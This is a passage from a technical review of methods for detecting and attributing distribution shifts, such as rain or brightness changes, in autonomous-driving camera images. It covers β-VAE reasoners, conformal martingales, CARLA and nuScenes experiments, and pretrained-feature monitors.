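If familiar levels of rain give readings near −2 and 2, a downpour that the encoder maps to 0 can score lower than all 2,000 calibration images. Its p-value is then 1, the weakest possible evidence of a shift, and the martingale falls.

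*Resultant* (2024) reports that a VAE may place OOD images closer to the standard normal than familiar images when the familiar data have a complex distribution. This may have contributed to the tuned β-VAE's AUROC of 0.25 on an unseen city.

The weakness probably mattered less in the CARLA scenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the informative dimensions of their model have a mean close to 0 and a variance close to 1. If the readings for familiar images cluster near that mean, most changes will move the reading away from the cluster. But this is a property of one trained network, and another training run might not produce it.

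A better reference distribution would address the cause. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) replaces the standard normal distribution with one estimated from the training data, which increased the difference between the average scores of familiar and OOD rain images. The mixture model of Rahiminasab and colleagues serves the same purpose.

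### Five scenes in CARLA

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the complete system on five scenes of 20 seconds, or 260 frames, each. In four of them the conditions changed after two seconds. (The caption of the table of scenes gives 20 seconds, which would leave no time for the change.)

| Scene | What changed | Detector | Rain reasoner | Brightness reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | nothing | low | low | low |
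| Heavy rain | precipitation from 40% to 60% | high | high | low |
| High brightness | brightness from 25% to 60% | high | slight movement | high |
| Both | precipitation from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% | high | high | high |
| New road | a road segment absent from training | high | slight movement | slight movement |

The plotted runs follow the reading rule in every scene. On the new road, the buildings and traffic lights were new, but rain and brightness stayed within the training range. The detector reacted at once, and neither reasoner crossed its threshold.

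The two reasoners also belong to the detector set and barely moved, so most of the detector's reaction must have come from dimensions 0, 20 and 29. The selection procedure had picked those three for their response to rain and brightness, so their response to scenery was luck. They might not respond to every other unmodelled change, such as fog or a dirty lens, and if none of the five dimensions did, the system would report familiar conditions.

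All four changes were also abrupt, and each pushed at least one factor clearly outside its training range. Cai and Koutsoukos used a more gradual test. Their model had trained on precipitation of up to 20%, and in each run the rain increased slowly from a random starting level, sometimes crossing that limit. Across 200 runs and a dozen combinations of settings, their detectors caught all 92 OOD runs and raised a false alarm in at most two of the 108 familiar ones. Those detectors couldn't identify a cause, but the result suggests that the p-value and martingale steps can work when rain changes slowly.

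### Comparison with chains of one-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns only from familiar images and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their system with two such classifiers. The first, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar images close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. The second is an ordinary VAE with 1,024 latent dimensions that flags images it reconstructs badly.

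For each kind, they trained one classifier on images with varying rain and another on images with varying brightness. They then joined the two in a chain that raises an alarm if either classifier does.

On the new road, the paper reports a precision of 46% for the β-VAE system and roughly 1% for the classifiers and their chains. The comparison measures whether a system can recognize that rain and brightness are not the cause. The classifiers all flagged the new road, which is correct for a detector, but the researchers counted this as a false alarm about rain or brightness. A chain could hardly have done well because it has no output that means "something else has changed", so the 1% is due more to this missing option than to poor detection.

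Ramakrishna and colleagues also conclude that a chain can't identify causes at all, which seems too strong. When only rain or only brightness changed, the classifier trained on the other factor mostly did not react. Anyone who checked the two classifiers' outputs separately could therefore have told rain from brightness in those scenes. This would have failed on the new road, where both classifiers reacted and the answer would have been "rain and brightness". The β-VAE system's real advantage in this experiment is that its reasoners did not react when something else changed.

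The 46% is hard to interpret because the paper describes precision and recall correctly in words but swaps their formulas. If the researchers followed the descriptions, more than half of the system's positive decisions on the new road were wrong. If they used the printed formula, the system missed more than half of the frames it should have flagged.

Neither version matches the plotted run well, in which the detector reacts immediately and both reasoners stay low. The precision figures come from 20 runs of each scene, and the plot shows a short segment of one, so the other runs may have gone less smoothly. Being right a little less than half the time is much better than being right 1% of the time, but it's a weak basis for choosing between controllers.

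### Time, memory and distance travelled

Naming a cause adds little to the running time. On one processor core, the reasoners take about 9 milliseconds per frame and run alongside the detector, which takes 74 milliseconds. The chains are faster, at 43 milliseconds for Deep SVDD and 57 for the reconstruction VAEs.

The advantage of the single β-VAE network is its lower memory use. The detector uses 2.49 GB and the reasoners another 0.23 GB, compared with 6.4 GB for the Deep SVDD chain and 7.2 GB for the VAE chain. A chain needs a separate network for every factor, while the β-VAE system needs only one encoder and can leave out the decoder when the car is driving.

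Ramakrishna and colleagues extend this comparison to nuScenes, a real driving dataset with 38 labels. They estimate that a VAE chain would need 136.8 GB of memory and their own design 10.96 GB. The memory saving is real for two factors, but it is speculative for 38 because the estimate assumes that a single network can provide a usable reasoner for each label. Their best CARLA model has 30 dimensions, fewer than the number of labels, and even its two reasoners respond partly to the same changes.

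The average delay between a change and the detector's alarm was 12.6 frames, or 0.97 seconds. The chains took about as long, at 11.2 and 12.9 frames. How much the delay matters depends on speed:

- at the tested 0.5 metres per second, the car travels 0.48 metres before the alarm;
- at 50 km/h, it would travel 13.5 metres.

The simulated car was moving more slowly than a person walks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an alarm would come in time on an ordinary street. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their braking system at starting speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. Their average delays ranged from 12 to 21 frames at 20 frames a second, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. At a steady 95 km/h, a car covers 16 to 28 metres in that time, which is a large part of the roughly 100 metres between the car and the obstacle when the braking task began.

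The settings alone explain most of the delay in the β-VAE system. Suppose the frames before a change are ordinary and every frame after it has a p-value of 1/2,000, the smallest above zero that the calibration set allows. The logarithm of the martingale then passes 14 at the sixth new frame, and the cumulative sum passes 100 at about the twelfth. Even an extreme change would take nearly as long to detect as the average change in the experiment. The same calculation gives 14 frames for a reasoner, more than the reported average of about 11.5. The reported average may be lower because the software allows smaller p-values, or because the frames before the change already looked slightly unusual, as they could in a scene that starts at 40% precipitation.

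A shorter window or a lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that the window should depend on the car's speed and frame rate, and they kept it at 20 frames only because the speed was constant. At 50 km/h, 20 frames would cover 21 metres of road instead of three quarters of a metre. The frames would overlap less, which would make them more independent, but the scenery could change within the window, so the frames might no longer come from one set of conditions.

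### Detecting a sudden change

Conditions can also change abruptly while staying within the training range, as when light rain suddenly becomes moderate. Ramakrishna and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, change-point detection, in which the system decides whether the current frame differs from the previous ones. They argue that abrupt changes raise the risk of a collision.

Their method averages the detector's KL score over the last 20 frames and feeds this average into a cumulative sum with ω = 0.75 and a threshold of 1.2, without using the p-values or the martingale. They tested it on three 50-second scenes. Nothing changed in the first, brightness rose at 17.5 seconds in the second, and brightness was high only between 9.5 and 29.5 seconds in the third. The system raised no alarm in the first scene and identified the changes in the other two with a delay of about 11 frames.

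As printed, however, the rule compares the average score with a fixed level of 0.75, rather than comparing the current frame with earlier ones. If the average jumped from 0.2 to 0.6, the sum would stay at zero, and if it moved from 1 to 2, the sum would already have been rising before the change. This problem doesn't show up in the tests because the brightness changes evidently carried the score across the fixed level. A sudden change between two familiar levels of rain, the case that would justify a separate method, might go undetected.

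*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that classical change detectors such as cumulative sums make strong assumptions about the data before and after a change, although the form of the change is usually unknown in practice. Ramakrishna and colleagues avoid modelling the change, but they have to choose the fixed level by hand.

### A smaller model for a small computer

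A car's computer also has to run the driving model, so the network used to explain alarms should be small. In their 2025 follow-up, Rahiminasab and colleagues compress the encoder of the rule-trained VAE and try to keep rain in dimension 3 and city in dimension 6. Rahiminasab's thesis includes an earlier form of the method.

The method is a type of distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". The researchers remove a fixed share of the neurons from each layer and train the remaining network to produce the same bell curves as the teacher. The main loss is the average of the KL divergences between teacher and student in both directions.

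Matching the code on average could still blur the few dimensions that matter for attribution, so the training adds two constraints. Both use pairs of images that differ in one factor. For each image the method draws a value a from the teacher's bell curve and measures how well the student's curve, with mean μ and variance σ², predicts it:

I = −½[ln σ² + (a − μ)²/σ²].

The adaptability constraint requires I in the reserved dimension to be about the same for both images, so the student must follow the teacher as closely in moderate rain as in low rain. The isolation constraint requires the difference in I between the two images to be about the same in the reserved dimension as in the average of the other dimensions. Training increases a constraint's weight while the student violates it by more than a small margin.

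As printed, both constraints work in only one direction. The loss is the value for one image minus the value for the other, and training penalises it only when it is too large, not when it is too negative. A student that followed the teacher badly on the first image of every pair and well on the second would satisfy the adaptability constraint, even though that constraint is meant to prevent this. The main loss would still discourage it.

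Rahiminasab and colleagues tested the result on the same CARLA images as before and measured its speed on the processor of a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer.

| | Full encoder | Half the neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Time per image | 132 ms | 54 ms |
| AUROC, rain | 0.97 | about 0.86 |
| AUROC, city | 0.88 | about 0.80 |

(The sizes count only the network's stored numbers, so they aren't comparable with the gigabytes above, which measure all the memory in use.)

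At 13 frames a second, the full encoder would be too slow for this computer, but the smaller one would keep up. Compression causes a substantial initial drop in AUROC. The chance that the rain dimension ranks a familiar image above an OOD one rises from 3% to 14%, and for city it rises from 12% to 20%. The paper describes the performance as preserved because the AUROC then stays stable until the researchers have removed about 70% of the neurons for rain and 50% for city.

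The evidence that the student stays disentangled is also indirect. Rahiminasab and colleagues show that the constraint losses settle at their margins and that each reserved dimension still detects its own factor. They don't report how much information the student's rain dimension contains about the city, although they measured it for the original rule-trained VAE.

The paper also derives a bound on how much worse the student could do on new images than on its training images. The bound covers only images from the training distribution, so it wouldn't apply to a downpour. It is also too loose to be useful. With the paper's listed values and 3,000 training images, the printed formula limits the distillation loss only to about 10³⁷, but that loss can never exceed 1.

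## How far the separation holds on real roads and realistic images

The CARLA simulator can make rain heavier without changing anything else in the scene, but this is seldom possible on real roads. The tuned β-VAE team tested its approach on real driving images in 2020 and 2021, but neither test included rain. Most other evidence on realistic images comes from robots, toy objects and faces, where researchers have better control over the factors or better labels for them.

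### One model per factor on nuScenes

Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, worked with nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 real driving scenes of 20 seconds each. A short description of every scene mentions such things as time of day, weather, traffic and pedestrians. The team chose time of day, traffic and pedestrians as its factors. Each factor had its own β-VAE, and the detector read a single latent dimension from each. The procedure was:

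1. Train β-VAEs on 1,000 images that share one value of the factor, such as day, while the other factors vary. Try β from 1.0 to 1.9 and between 5 and 30 dimensions.
2. Among the models with a low training loss, prefer one that rebuilds images with the other value badly and has a low average KL divergence.
3. Compare each dimension's average KL divergence on the training images with its average on a validation set that contains both values. Keep the dimension with the largest difference.
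4. Set a threshold at the 70th percentile of the training scores or higher, so that most validation images land above it.

An image that scores above the threshold counts as changed in that factor. Each test used 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images.

| Factor | Familiar → unfamiliar | Threshold (percentile of training scores) | Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
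| Time of day | day → night | 4.0 (75th) | 1% | 95% |
| Traffic | low, no pedestrians → high, with pedestrians | 1.45 (70th) | 10% | 74% |
| Pedestrians | the same images as for traffic | 0.06 (92nd) | 0% | 100% |

The night result is the most convincing of the three, because night changes almost every pixel. But the chosen dimension may not encode time of day. The model trained only on daytime images, and it doesn't need a latent dimension for a factor that never varies in training. The dimension probably encodes something that varies among daytime images, perhaps overall brightness, which falls far outside its usual range at night. If so, a tunnel or a thunderstorm could set off the same alarm.

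The method also needs examples of the unfamiliar condition. Both the dimension and the threshold depend on validation images that include night, so the detector recognises night as a known alternative to day. This setup would be impossible for a condition nobody had recorded.

The false-alarm rates look too low for the thresholds. A threshold at the 75th percentile leaves a quarter of the training images above it, so about 25 of 100 new daytime images should exceed it, yet only 1% did. If the images were independent and came from the same conditions, the chance of one alarm or none would be about one in a hundred billion. The rate is probably so low because the familiar test images, as the paper describes them, came from the same scene, while the night images came from several. On a wider range of daytime roads, it would probably be much closer to 25%. Sundar and colleagues report "very few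 false positives" but also write that their single threshold causes many.

The traffic and pedestrian results are much weaker evidence that the detectors can identify which factor has shifted. Both detectors were trained on the same 1,000 images and tested on the same images, and every unfamiliar image had both heavy traffic and pedestrians. A detector that responded only to cars could score perfectly on pedestrians, and one that responded to tall buildings might do well on both tests. The pedestrian detector even separates these images by traffic better than the traffic detector does. It flags all the high-traffic images and none of the low-traffic ones, while the traffic detector flags 74% of the high-traffic images and 10% of the low-traffic ones. Images of heavy traffic without pedestrians, and of pedestrians without traffic, would have shown whether each detector responds to its own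 factor.

The paper also doesn't report how often a detector reacts to a factor other than its own, such as the night detector reacting to traffic. All three models processed the test images, but the team scored each detector only on its own factor.

The pedestrian detector is doubtful for another reason. None of the β-VAEs could reconstruct pedestrians, as expected, since their training images contained none. The team therefore chose a model by its average KL divergence alone. 92% of the training images have a KL divergence below 0.06 in the dimension the team then selected. If the variance is 1, the mean is then within about 0.35 of zero, so the dimension carried almost no information about the training images. Something in the busy scenes shifted this dimension, but there is no evidence that it was the pedestrians.

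Sundar and colleagues also found that when the background varied a lot between scenes, background information filled every latent dimension, and they could not find one that followed traffic or pedestrians. Increasing the number of dimensions to 100 didn't help. Trees, buildings and shadows change far more pixels than a pedestrian does, so a β-VAE encodes them first.

### A short trial on nuImages

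In 2021, Ramakrishna and colleagues applied the tuned β-VAE, which uses one network for all factors, to a small part of nuImages. This dataset, derived from nuScenes, has 93,000 images recorded at two per second, with labels for vehicles, people and other foreground objects. They describe their results as preliminary.

The training images came from four scenes with medium (1 to 5) or high (more than 5) numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, so the unfamiliar condition was the absence of pedestrians or vehicles. The search selected 30 dimensions and β = 1.1, with a MIG of 0.0006, a third of the already tiny best value in CARLA. The detector used four dimensions, including one as the traffic reasoner and another as the pedestrian reasoner.

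Both test scenes came from sunny days on similar roads. In the familiar one, the detector flagged none of the 30 images, and the traffic reasoner reacted wrongly to two. The other scene had traffic or pedestrians but never both. There, the detector missed the first five of 70 images, the pedestrian reasoner missed the first nine, and each flagged all the rest. At two images per second, those delays are 2.5 and 4.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 and 60 metres.

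The traffic reasoner's output stayed mostly flat in the second scene. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the traffic there, so it is unclear whether the system identified the right cause. According to one passage, traffic was within the training range for most images, which would make the flat output correct. Another passage puts traffic at mostly zero, which would mean the reasoner missed a change. The pedestrian result holds either way, but it comes from one short scene.

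The alarm was also set to trigger far more easily than in CARLA. The cumulative sum subtracted only 2 per frame, instead of 14 for the CARLA detector and 18 for its reasoners. With the trial's window of 30 images, p-values of about 0.21 are enough to hold the log martingale at 2, so an image need only look stranger than about four fifths of the familiar ones. The team's plot of the log martingale ends at 10, and if the curves stayed within that range, the CARLA settings would have produced no alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the martingale's slow growth to background details such as sun glare, trees and traffic lights.

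They list several obstacles to using real data:

- The labels are coarse and cover mainly objects such as cars and pedestrians.
- Scenes contain time gaps, especially after the split into training and test sets. Gaps undermine the assumption that neighbouring frames differ mainly by noise.
- Few similar scenes differ in one chosen factor.
- No scenes show a factor changing gradually, which the ranking of dimensions relies on.

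Better annotation could fix the first problem. The shortage of scenes that differ in only one factor is harder to fix, because recording more ordinary driving doesn't produce them.

### When rain brings darkness with it

On a real road, rain comes with a darker sky, headlight reflections on wet asphalt, and fewer pedestrians. Reflections are a direct effect of rain, so a rain dimension that includes them does little harm. But darkness also occurs without rain, at dusk or in a tunnel, so a system that learned rain and darkness together could report rain in a dry tunnel.

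Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that correlation between the true factors works against disentanglement. If the factors are correlated but the model assumes independent latent dimensions, as a VAE does, then under mild smoothness conditions the model can match the true distribution of images only if its code is entangled. When the factors are independent, the impossibility theorem implies that aligned and entangled codes can match the distribution equally well.

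A small example shows why. Let r be rain and d darkness, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. A code with one dimension for each has dependent dimensions. This dependence adds −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.5 nats per image, to the KL term. The following code avoids the cost:

u₁ = (r + d)/√3.6

u₂ = (r − d)/√0.4

Both dimensions have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. u₁ measures bad weather in general, and u₂ measures rain without darkness or darkness without rain. In an ordinary storm that raises both factors by 3, u₁ rises by 3.2 and u₂ doesn't change. If only rain rises by 3, u₁ rises by 1.6 and u₂ by 4.7. If only darkness does, u₁ still rises by 1.6 but u₂ falls by 4.7. The KL score ignores the sign, so when the variance is 1 it is 1.25 for u₁ and 11.25 for u₂ in both cases. A detector would easily notice the unusual combination, but a reasoner based on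 these scores couldn't tell rain from darkness. Raising β makes this worse because it multiplies the penalty on the aligned code.

To measure this effect in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 unsupervised models with the six methods from the large 2019 comparison. In each data set, they correlated one pair of factors and scored how hard the pair was to separate in the code. A higher score means more entanglement.

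| Data set and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The damage was severe on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets, where even uncorrelated pairs were harder to separate. In strongly correlated Shapes3D models, the two dimensions typically behaved like u₁ and u₂, with one following the shared trend and the other following departures from it. Standard disentanglement scores, which are computed over all factors, didn't reveal the problem. A driving model could likewise have a good average MIG while failing to separate rain from darkness.

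The same paper tests two remedies. The first uses a few labels after training to predict the two factors from the two mixed dimensions. With 100 labels and a simple linear regression, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongly correlated pair and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the medium correlation. In the example above, the regression would learn that r is proportional to 1.9u₁ + 0.63u₂. Linear regression fails in some cases, such as when more than two dimensions are mixed or when a factor, like road type, has no natural order.

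The second remedy uses pairs of images that differ in one factor. With these pairs, the models often reached perfect disentanglement scores, however strong the correlation was. The pairs followed the correlation too, so when one of the correlated factors changed, it usually changed only slightly. This is encouraging for the rule-trained VAE, which also relies on controlled comparisons, although its CARLA experiment had no correlated factors to separate. It remains unclear whether anyone can collect pairs of images from real roads in which the rain changes but the darkness stays the same.

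Even full labels don't help if training enforces the wrong kind of independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that no code can keep correlated factors in fully independent parts. If rain and darkness are correlated, a part that tracks rain must be correlated with a part that tracks darkness. The paper instead requires conditional independence, which allows the parts to be related only through the factors themselves. Codes trained this way remained reliable when the correlation changed, whereas ordinary supervised training and a penalty on all information shared between the parts both failed on correlated, noisy data.

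### Combinations absent from training

Suppose a model is trained on heavy rain under dark skies and on dry roads in sunshine, then tested on heavy rain in bright sunshine. Only the combination is new, so a good latent code should give values for rain and brightness that are each within the range found in training.

Some models can rebuild combinations of factors that were missing from training, at least in simple images. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed certain combinations, such as a thick 7, from a set of handwritten digits and retrained its model, which could still rebuild the missing digits. Träuble and colleagues examined one model trained on Shapes3D images in which size and angle were strongly correlated. It rebuilt combinations of the two that had zero probability in training, and their codes extended the pattern of the training codes in an orderly way. However,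 the two latent dimensions still mixed size and angle, so reading either dimension alone would have given the wrong cause.

Results are worse in harder tests. Tonnaer (2023), in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, left increasingly large sets of factor combinations out of simple image data. Both ordinary disentanglement models and a VAE built around the symmetries of the factors, such as rotation, struggled in the more challenging settings. The symmetry-based model's encoder often still placed unseen combinations sensibly when its decoder could not rebuild them. An alarm uses only the encoder, so blurry reconstructions of a sunlit downpour would not prove that the rain reading was wrong.

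*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites findings from 2024 that highly disentangled models can still fail on new combinations of factors when those factors interact. Rain and night interact because rain that dulls the picture by day can add bright reflections of headlights after dark. A dimension learned from daytime images of rain may therefore not respond to rain at night.

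### From simulated images to photographs

A simulator can produce controlled pairs, so an obvious plan is to train the encoder in simulation and use it on images from a real camera. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this plan with a robot finger that pushes a cube. The researchers rendered a million simulated images and took 1,809 photographs of the real robot from the same viewpoint, with seven known factors such as joint angles and the cube's position. Some factors depended on others, since the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor.

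One study trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some without supervision and some on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only the paired training produced fully disentangled codes, and 29% of the models trained that way scored above 99% on DCI. With the usual small encoder of four convolutional layers, no model captured every factor, and factors that changed few pixels were the hardest to capture. The successful encoder had 23 convolutional layers. The driving studies used encoders with only four or five, on far more complex scenes.

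The researchers then trained small predictors to read the factor values from each code, and tested them in three situations:

- The cube had a colour that the predictor had not seen but the encoder had. Better disentanglement went with clearly lower errors.
- The cube had a colour that the encoder had not seen either. The relationship was weaker.
- The images were real photographs. The relationship was "minor at best".

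Disentanglement helped least when the encoder was outside its training range, as in the second and third situations, which is when an alarm for unfamiliar conditions has to work. The test also left out predictions of the cube's colour, the factor that had shifted. It therefore measured whether readings of the other factors stayed accurate, which helps avoid blaming the wrong factor, but not whether a reading of the colour would have changed correctly.

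Adding noise to the simulated training images improved transfer more than disentanglement did. The noise included broad light and dark patches meant to imitate the uneven lighting in the photographs. With this noise, the models could locate the cube in real photographs to within 5% of its range along each axis. For driving, similar noise might keep the rain reading steady under changing light, but it could also train the encoder to ignore some of the brightness changes that another dimension should measure.

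The robot experiment had a fixed camera, one object and a close visual match between simulation and reality. A street is much less controlled, so transfer would probably be even weaker in driving. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, a data set that allows a more gradual test by pairing real recordings of objects on a robot arm with renderings of increasing realism. An equivalent for driving would show the same street in the same weather both in CARLA and on camera. Researchers could use it to test how realistic the simulated rain has to be before the rain dimension works on real rain.

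### Benchmarks and methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved disentanglement on standard images but has not settled whether it works on realistic ones. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for sequences with several factors, covering video, audio and other time series. It compares six methods on six data sets and averages the applicable measures into a score from 0 to 1. The paper's own method, SSM-SKD, scored 0.95 on small animated characters and 0.96 on videos of coloured 3D shapes, but only 0.42 on Beijing air-quality records, the one real-world data set in the comparison, level with a plain VAE.

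The researchers also trained SSM-SKD on VoxCelebOne, a collection of real videos of people talking. They rebuilt two clips and tried to swap the apparent sex of the speakers without changing anything else. The swap was partly visible, but the pictures were blurry and the background changed along with the face. This result was judged by eye on a couple of examples, with no scores. Barami and colleagues report similar limitations in the other methods and attribute the problem to the trade-off VAE-style networks face between disentangling factors and rebuilding images.

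The benchmark used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to propose and label the factors in the face videos. On 100 samples, the model's labels matched human labels 92% of the time for background but only 72% for lighting. Labels of that quality might be enough to find a brightness dimension, but the correlation problem would return if the labelling errors varied with the weather.

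In *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) summarise nine papers from a workshop on realistic data and write that the field had until then been largely confined to synthetic data. One of the nine presents a driving model that separates scene content, weather and speed to generate street views from several angles, and it was tested on a custom driving data set. The model gets its weather code from labels, not from the camera image. It can therefore generate a street in different weather, but detecting a shift would require inferring the weather from the image.

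Newer methods often replace the VAE with stronger image generators. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the direction to move random noise to reach an image's code. An encoder describes each image with 20 factor codes, and each code accounts for a share of the predicted movement at every point in the picture. A penalty discourages the shares from overlapping.

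On MPI3D-toy, the simplest rendering of the robot-arm scenes, this method scored 0.71 on a DCI measure of how specific each part of the code is to one factor. The best VAE in the comparison scored 0.30. Chi and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, a set of real face photographs, where it scored 0.913 for how closely attributes matched single parts of the code, compared with 0.137 for a VAE. The method can therefore work on real photographs, but portraits are much more uniform than streets. The penalty on overlap could also cause problems for weather, since rain and brightness both affect the whole picture.

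The correlation problem has prompted methods with weaker assumptions. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, swap random parts of two images' codes and train the model so that the resulting image still looks realistic. Every combination of factor values must be possible, but the combinations need not be equally common. Heavy rain in bright light meets this requirement, but a generator trained on few such images might score it as unrealistic and push the model back towards mixing brightness with rain. The tests of attribute separation used rendered cars, coloured shapes and robot-arm images.

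Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, aim instead to recover a block of related factors, even if the factors within it can't be separated. They assume that some factors cause others and that the data come from several environments in which different causes have changed. Recovery is then possible under certain conditions. Enough environments must differ in distinct ways, and the block must contain the causes of everything in it, so one that includes wet-road reflections must also include rain. For a car, such a block might reveal that the weather has changed but not whether rain or darkness was responsible. That could be enough if both call for the same response. The experiments estimated the pose of a simulated robot.

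Checking any of these codes on real footage is hard because the usual scores require known factor values. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) propose a score that does not need them in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. It measures how differently the features of the data respond as each latent dimension varies, and the team tested it on seven image and tabular data sets. They also recommend training several models and matching up their dimensions. On street images, such a score could show that two dimensions have different effects, but someone would still have to establish that one of them follows rain.

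None of these works from 2025 and 2026 attributes a shift to rain or brightness in real driving footage, though a study elsewhere may have done so. The closest earlier tests are the day-and-night detector on nuScenes, which did not have to distinguish between possible causes, and the 2024 work of Das and colleagues with CARLA and Duckietown, which used rain the researchers generated.

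## Naming the changed condition without a disentangled model

Every attribution method described so far needs images that somebody has grouped or labelled by factor. An engineer could use the same images to train a network to estimate rain and brightness directly, without a latent code. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 driving study tested this obvious alternative. The one-class classifiers in the 2021 study never learned to recognise rain itself, and the 2022 study compared its VAE only with other disentanglement methods. Their results therefore can't show that disentangling is worth the extra effort.

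### Training on the labels directly

In CARLA the precipitation and brightness of every frame are known, so a network with two outputs could learn to estimate both. On the road, the system would compare each estimate with the range in the driving model's training data. If that range is 0 to 50% for both factors and the estimates are typically off by 3 points, an alarm threshold of 56% would allow for twice the typical error. A frame estimated at 60% precipitation and 20% brightness would then count as a rain shift.

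The group labels of the 2022 study would suit a classifier, but a simple one cannot output a value it wasn't trained on. If its only outputs are "low rain" and "moderate rain", it has to label a downpour as one of them, probably "moderate rain" and probably with high confidence. A regressor can in principle output a value above 50%, but its output, like a VAE's rain dimension, may level off there.

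More images would help, and they are easier to get for an estimator than for a driving model. The estimator needs only images labeled with the amount of rain, while the driving model needs recordings of good driving in that rain. An engineer could therefore train the estimator on downpours absent from the driving model's training data, and store the range of rain in that data as two numbers. A VAE could be trained on such images too, but the 2021 and 2022 studies trained theirs only on familiar conditions.

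Training a model directly on labelled conditions works well when the labels cover the conditions of interest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, fine-tuned a model on 8,448 labelled frames from the CARLA simulator to state the weather, road surface, time of day and artificial lighting. On 1,056 other frames, it got each of the four right at least 99% of the time, although near-identical frames in the training and test sets could have made this easier. For real roads, *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an F1 of 91.1% for a network fine-tuned on the Honda Scenes Dataset, which contains 80 hours of annotated video in varied road and weather conditions.

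The usual arguments for a disentangled code are weaker against this rival than against a chain of separate detectors:

- **One encoder for all factors.** A classifier with several outputs also needs only one encoder.
- **Ordered intensities.** A regressor learns the order from its labels, whereas the rule-trained VAE doesn't learn an order at all.
- **An "unknown cause" verdict.** Unlike the tuned β-VAE, a classifier for rain and brightness can't give one, but an engineer could run a general detector beside it.

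The classifier is probably more accurate on the labelled factors. The rule-trained VAE's rain dimension captured only about half of the available information about low and moderate rain, although its training groups indicated the rain level of every image.

Disentanglement is easier to justify when conditions are correlated. If most rainy training images are also dark, a classifier can score well by treating darkness as evidence of rain. The 2021 work on correlation shifts kept its codes reliable by penalizing conditional dependence, but an engineer could apply the same penalty to a classifier's features.

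Adding an "other" class to the classifier to cover unlisted causes requires training examples, which may not resemble what eventually goes wrong. Wang and colleagues examined Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on sample outliers. It scored nearly perfectly on small benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between the training and test outliers, and they found it hard to collect outliers that reflect every possible shift from a large data set. For a car, these shifts include the faults Hodge and colleagues list, such as blurred camera images and sensor mountings that vibrate more as they wear.

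### Density of pretrained features

A general detector can use a network that somebody else has already trained on a huge and varied set of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on street scenes. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass the driving model's training images through the pretrained network, which turns each one into a list of features (768 or 1,024 numbers for the models in the table below).
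2. Fit a probability density to these lists, using either a Gaussian mixture or a normalising flow.
3. Compute the density at the features of each new image.
4. Report a shift if the density is below a threshold, which the team sets with a few familiar and a few unfamiliar images.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The results in both columns are for a normalising flow. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a text description.

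| Shift | Missed with Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | Missed with CLIP (RN50x64) |
|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

The detector that does best overall is weak on real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic rain puts visible drops on the lens, while the real images show rain only in the surroundings. A monitor that catches all the synthetic rain may therefore be responding to the drops. The same caution applies to the rain dimensions trained in CARLA.

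The choice of pretrained network matters a lot. Two versions of DINOv2, another widely used model, missed at least 28% of the images in each of these tests. Larger and more varied pretraining doesn't always help with weather. With the same ResNet-50 design and a flow, a network trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had an AUROC of 0.93 on dense synthetic fog and 0.97 on synthetic rain, while CLIP's version had 0.86 and 0.95. The broader pretraining did help consistently on new objects.

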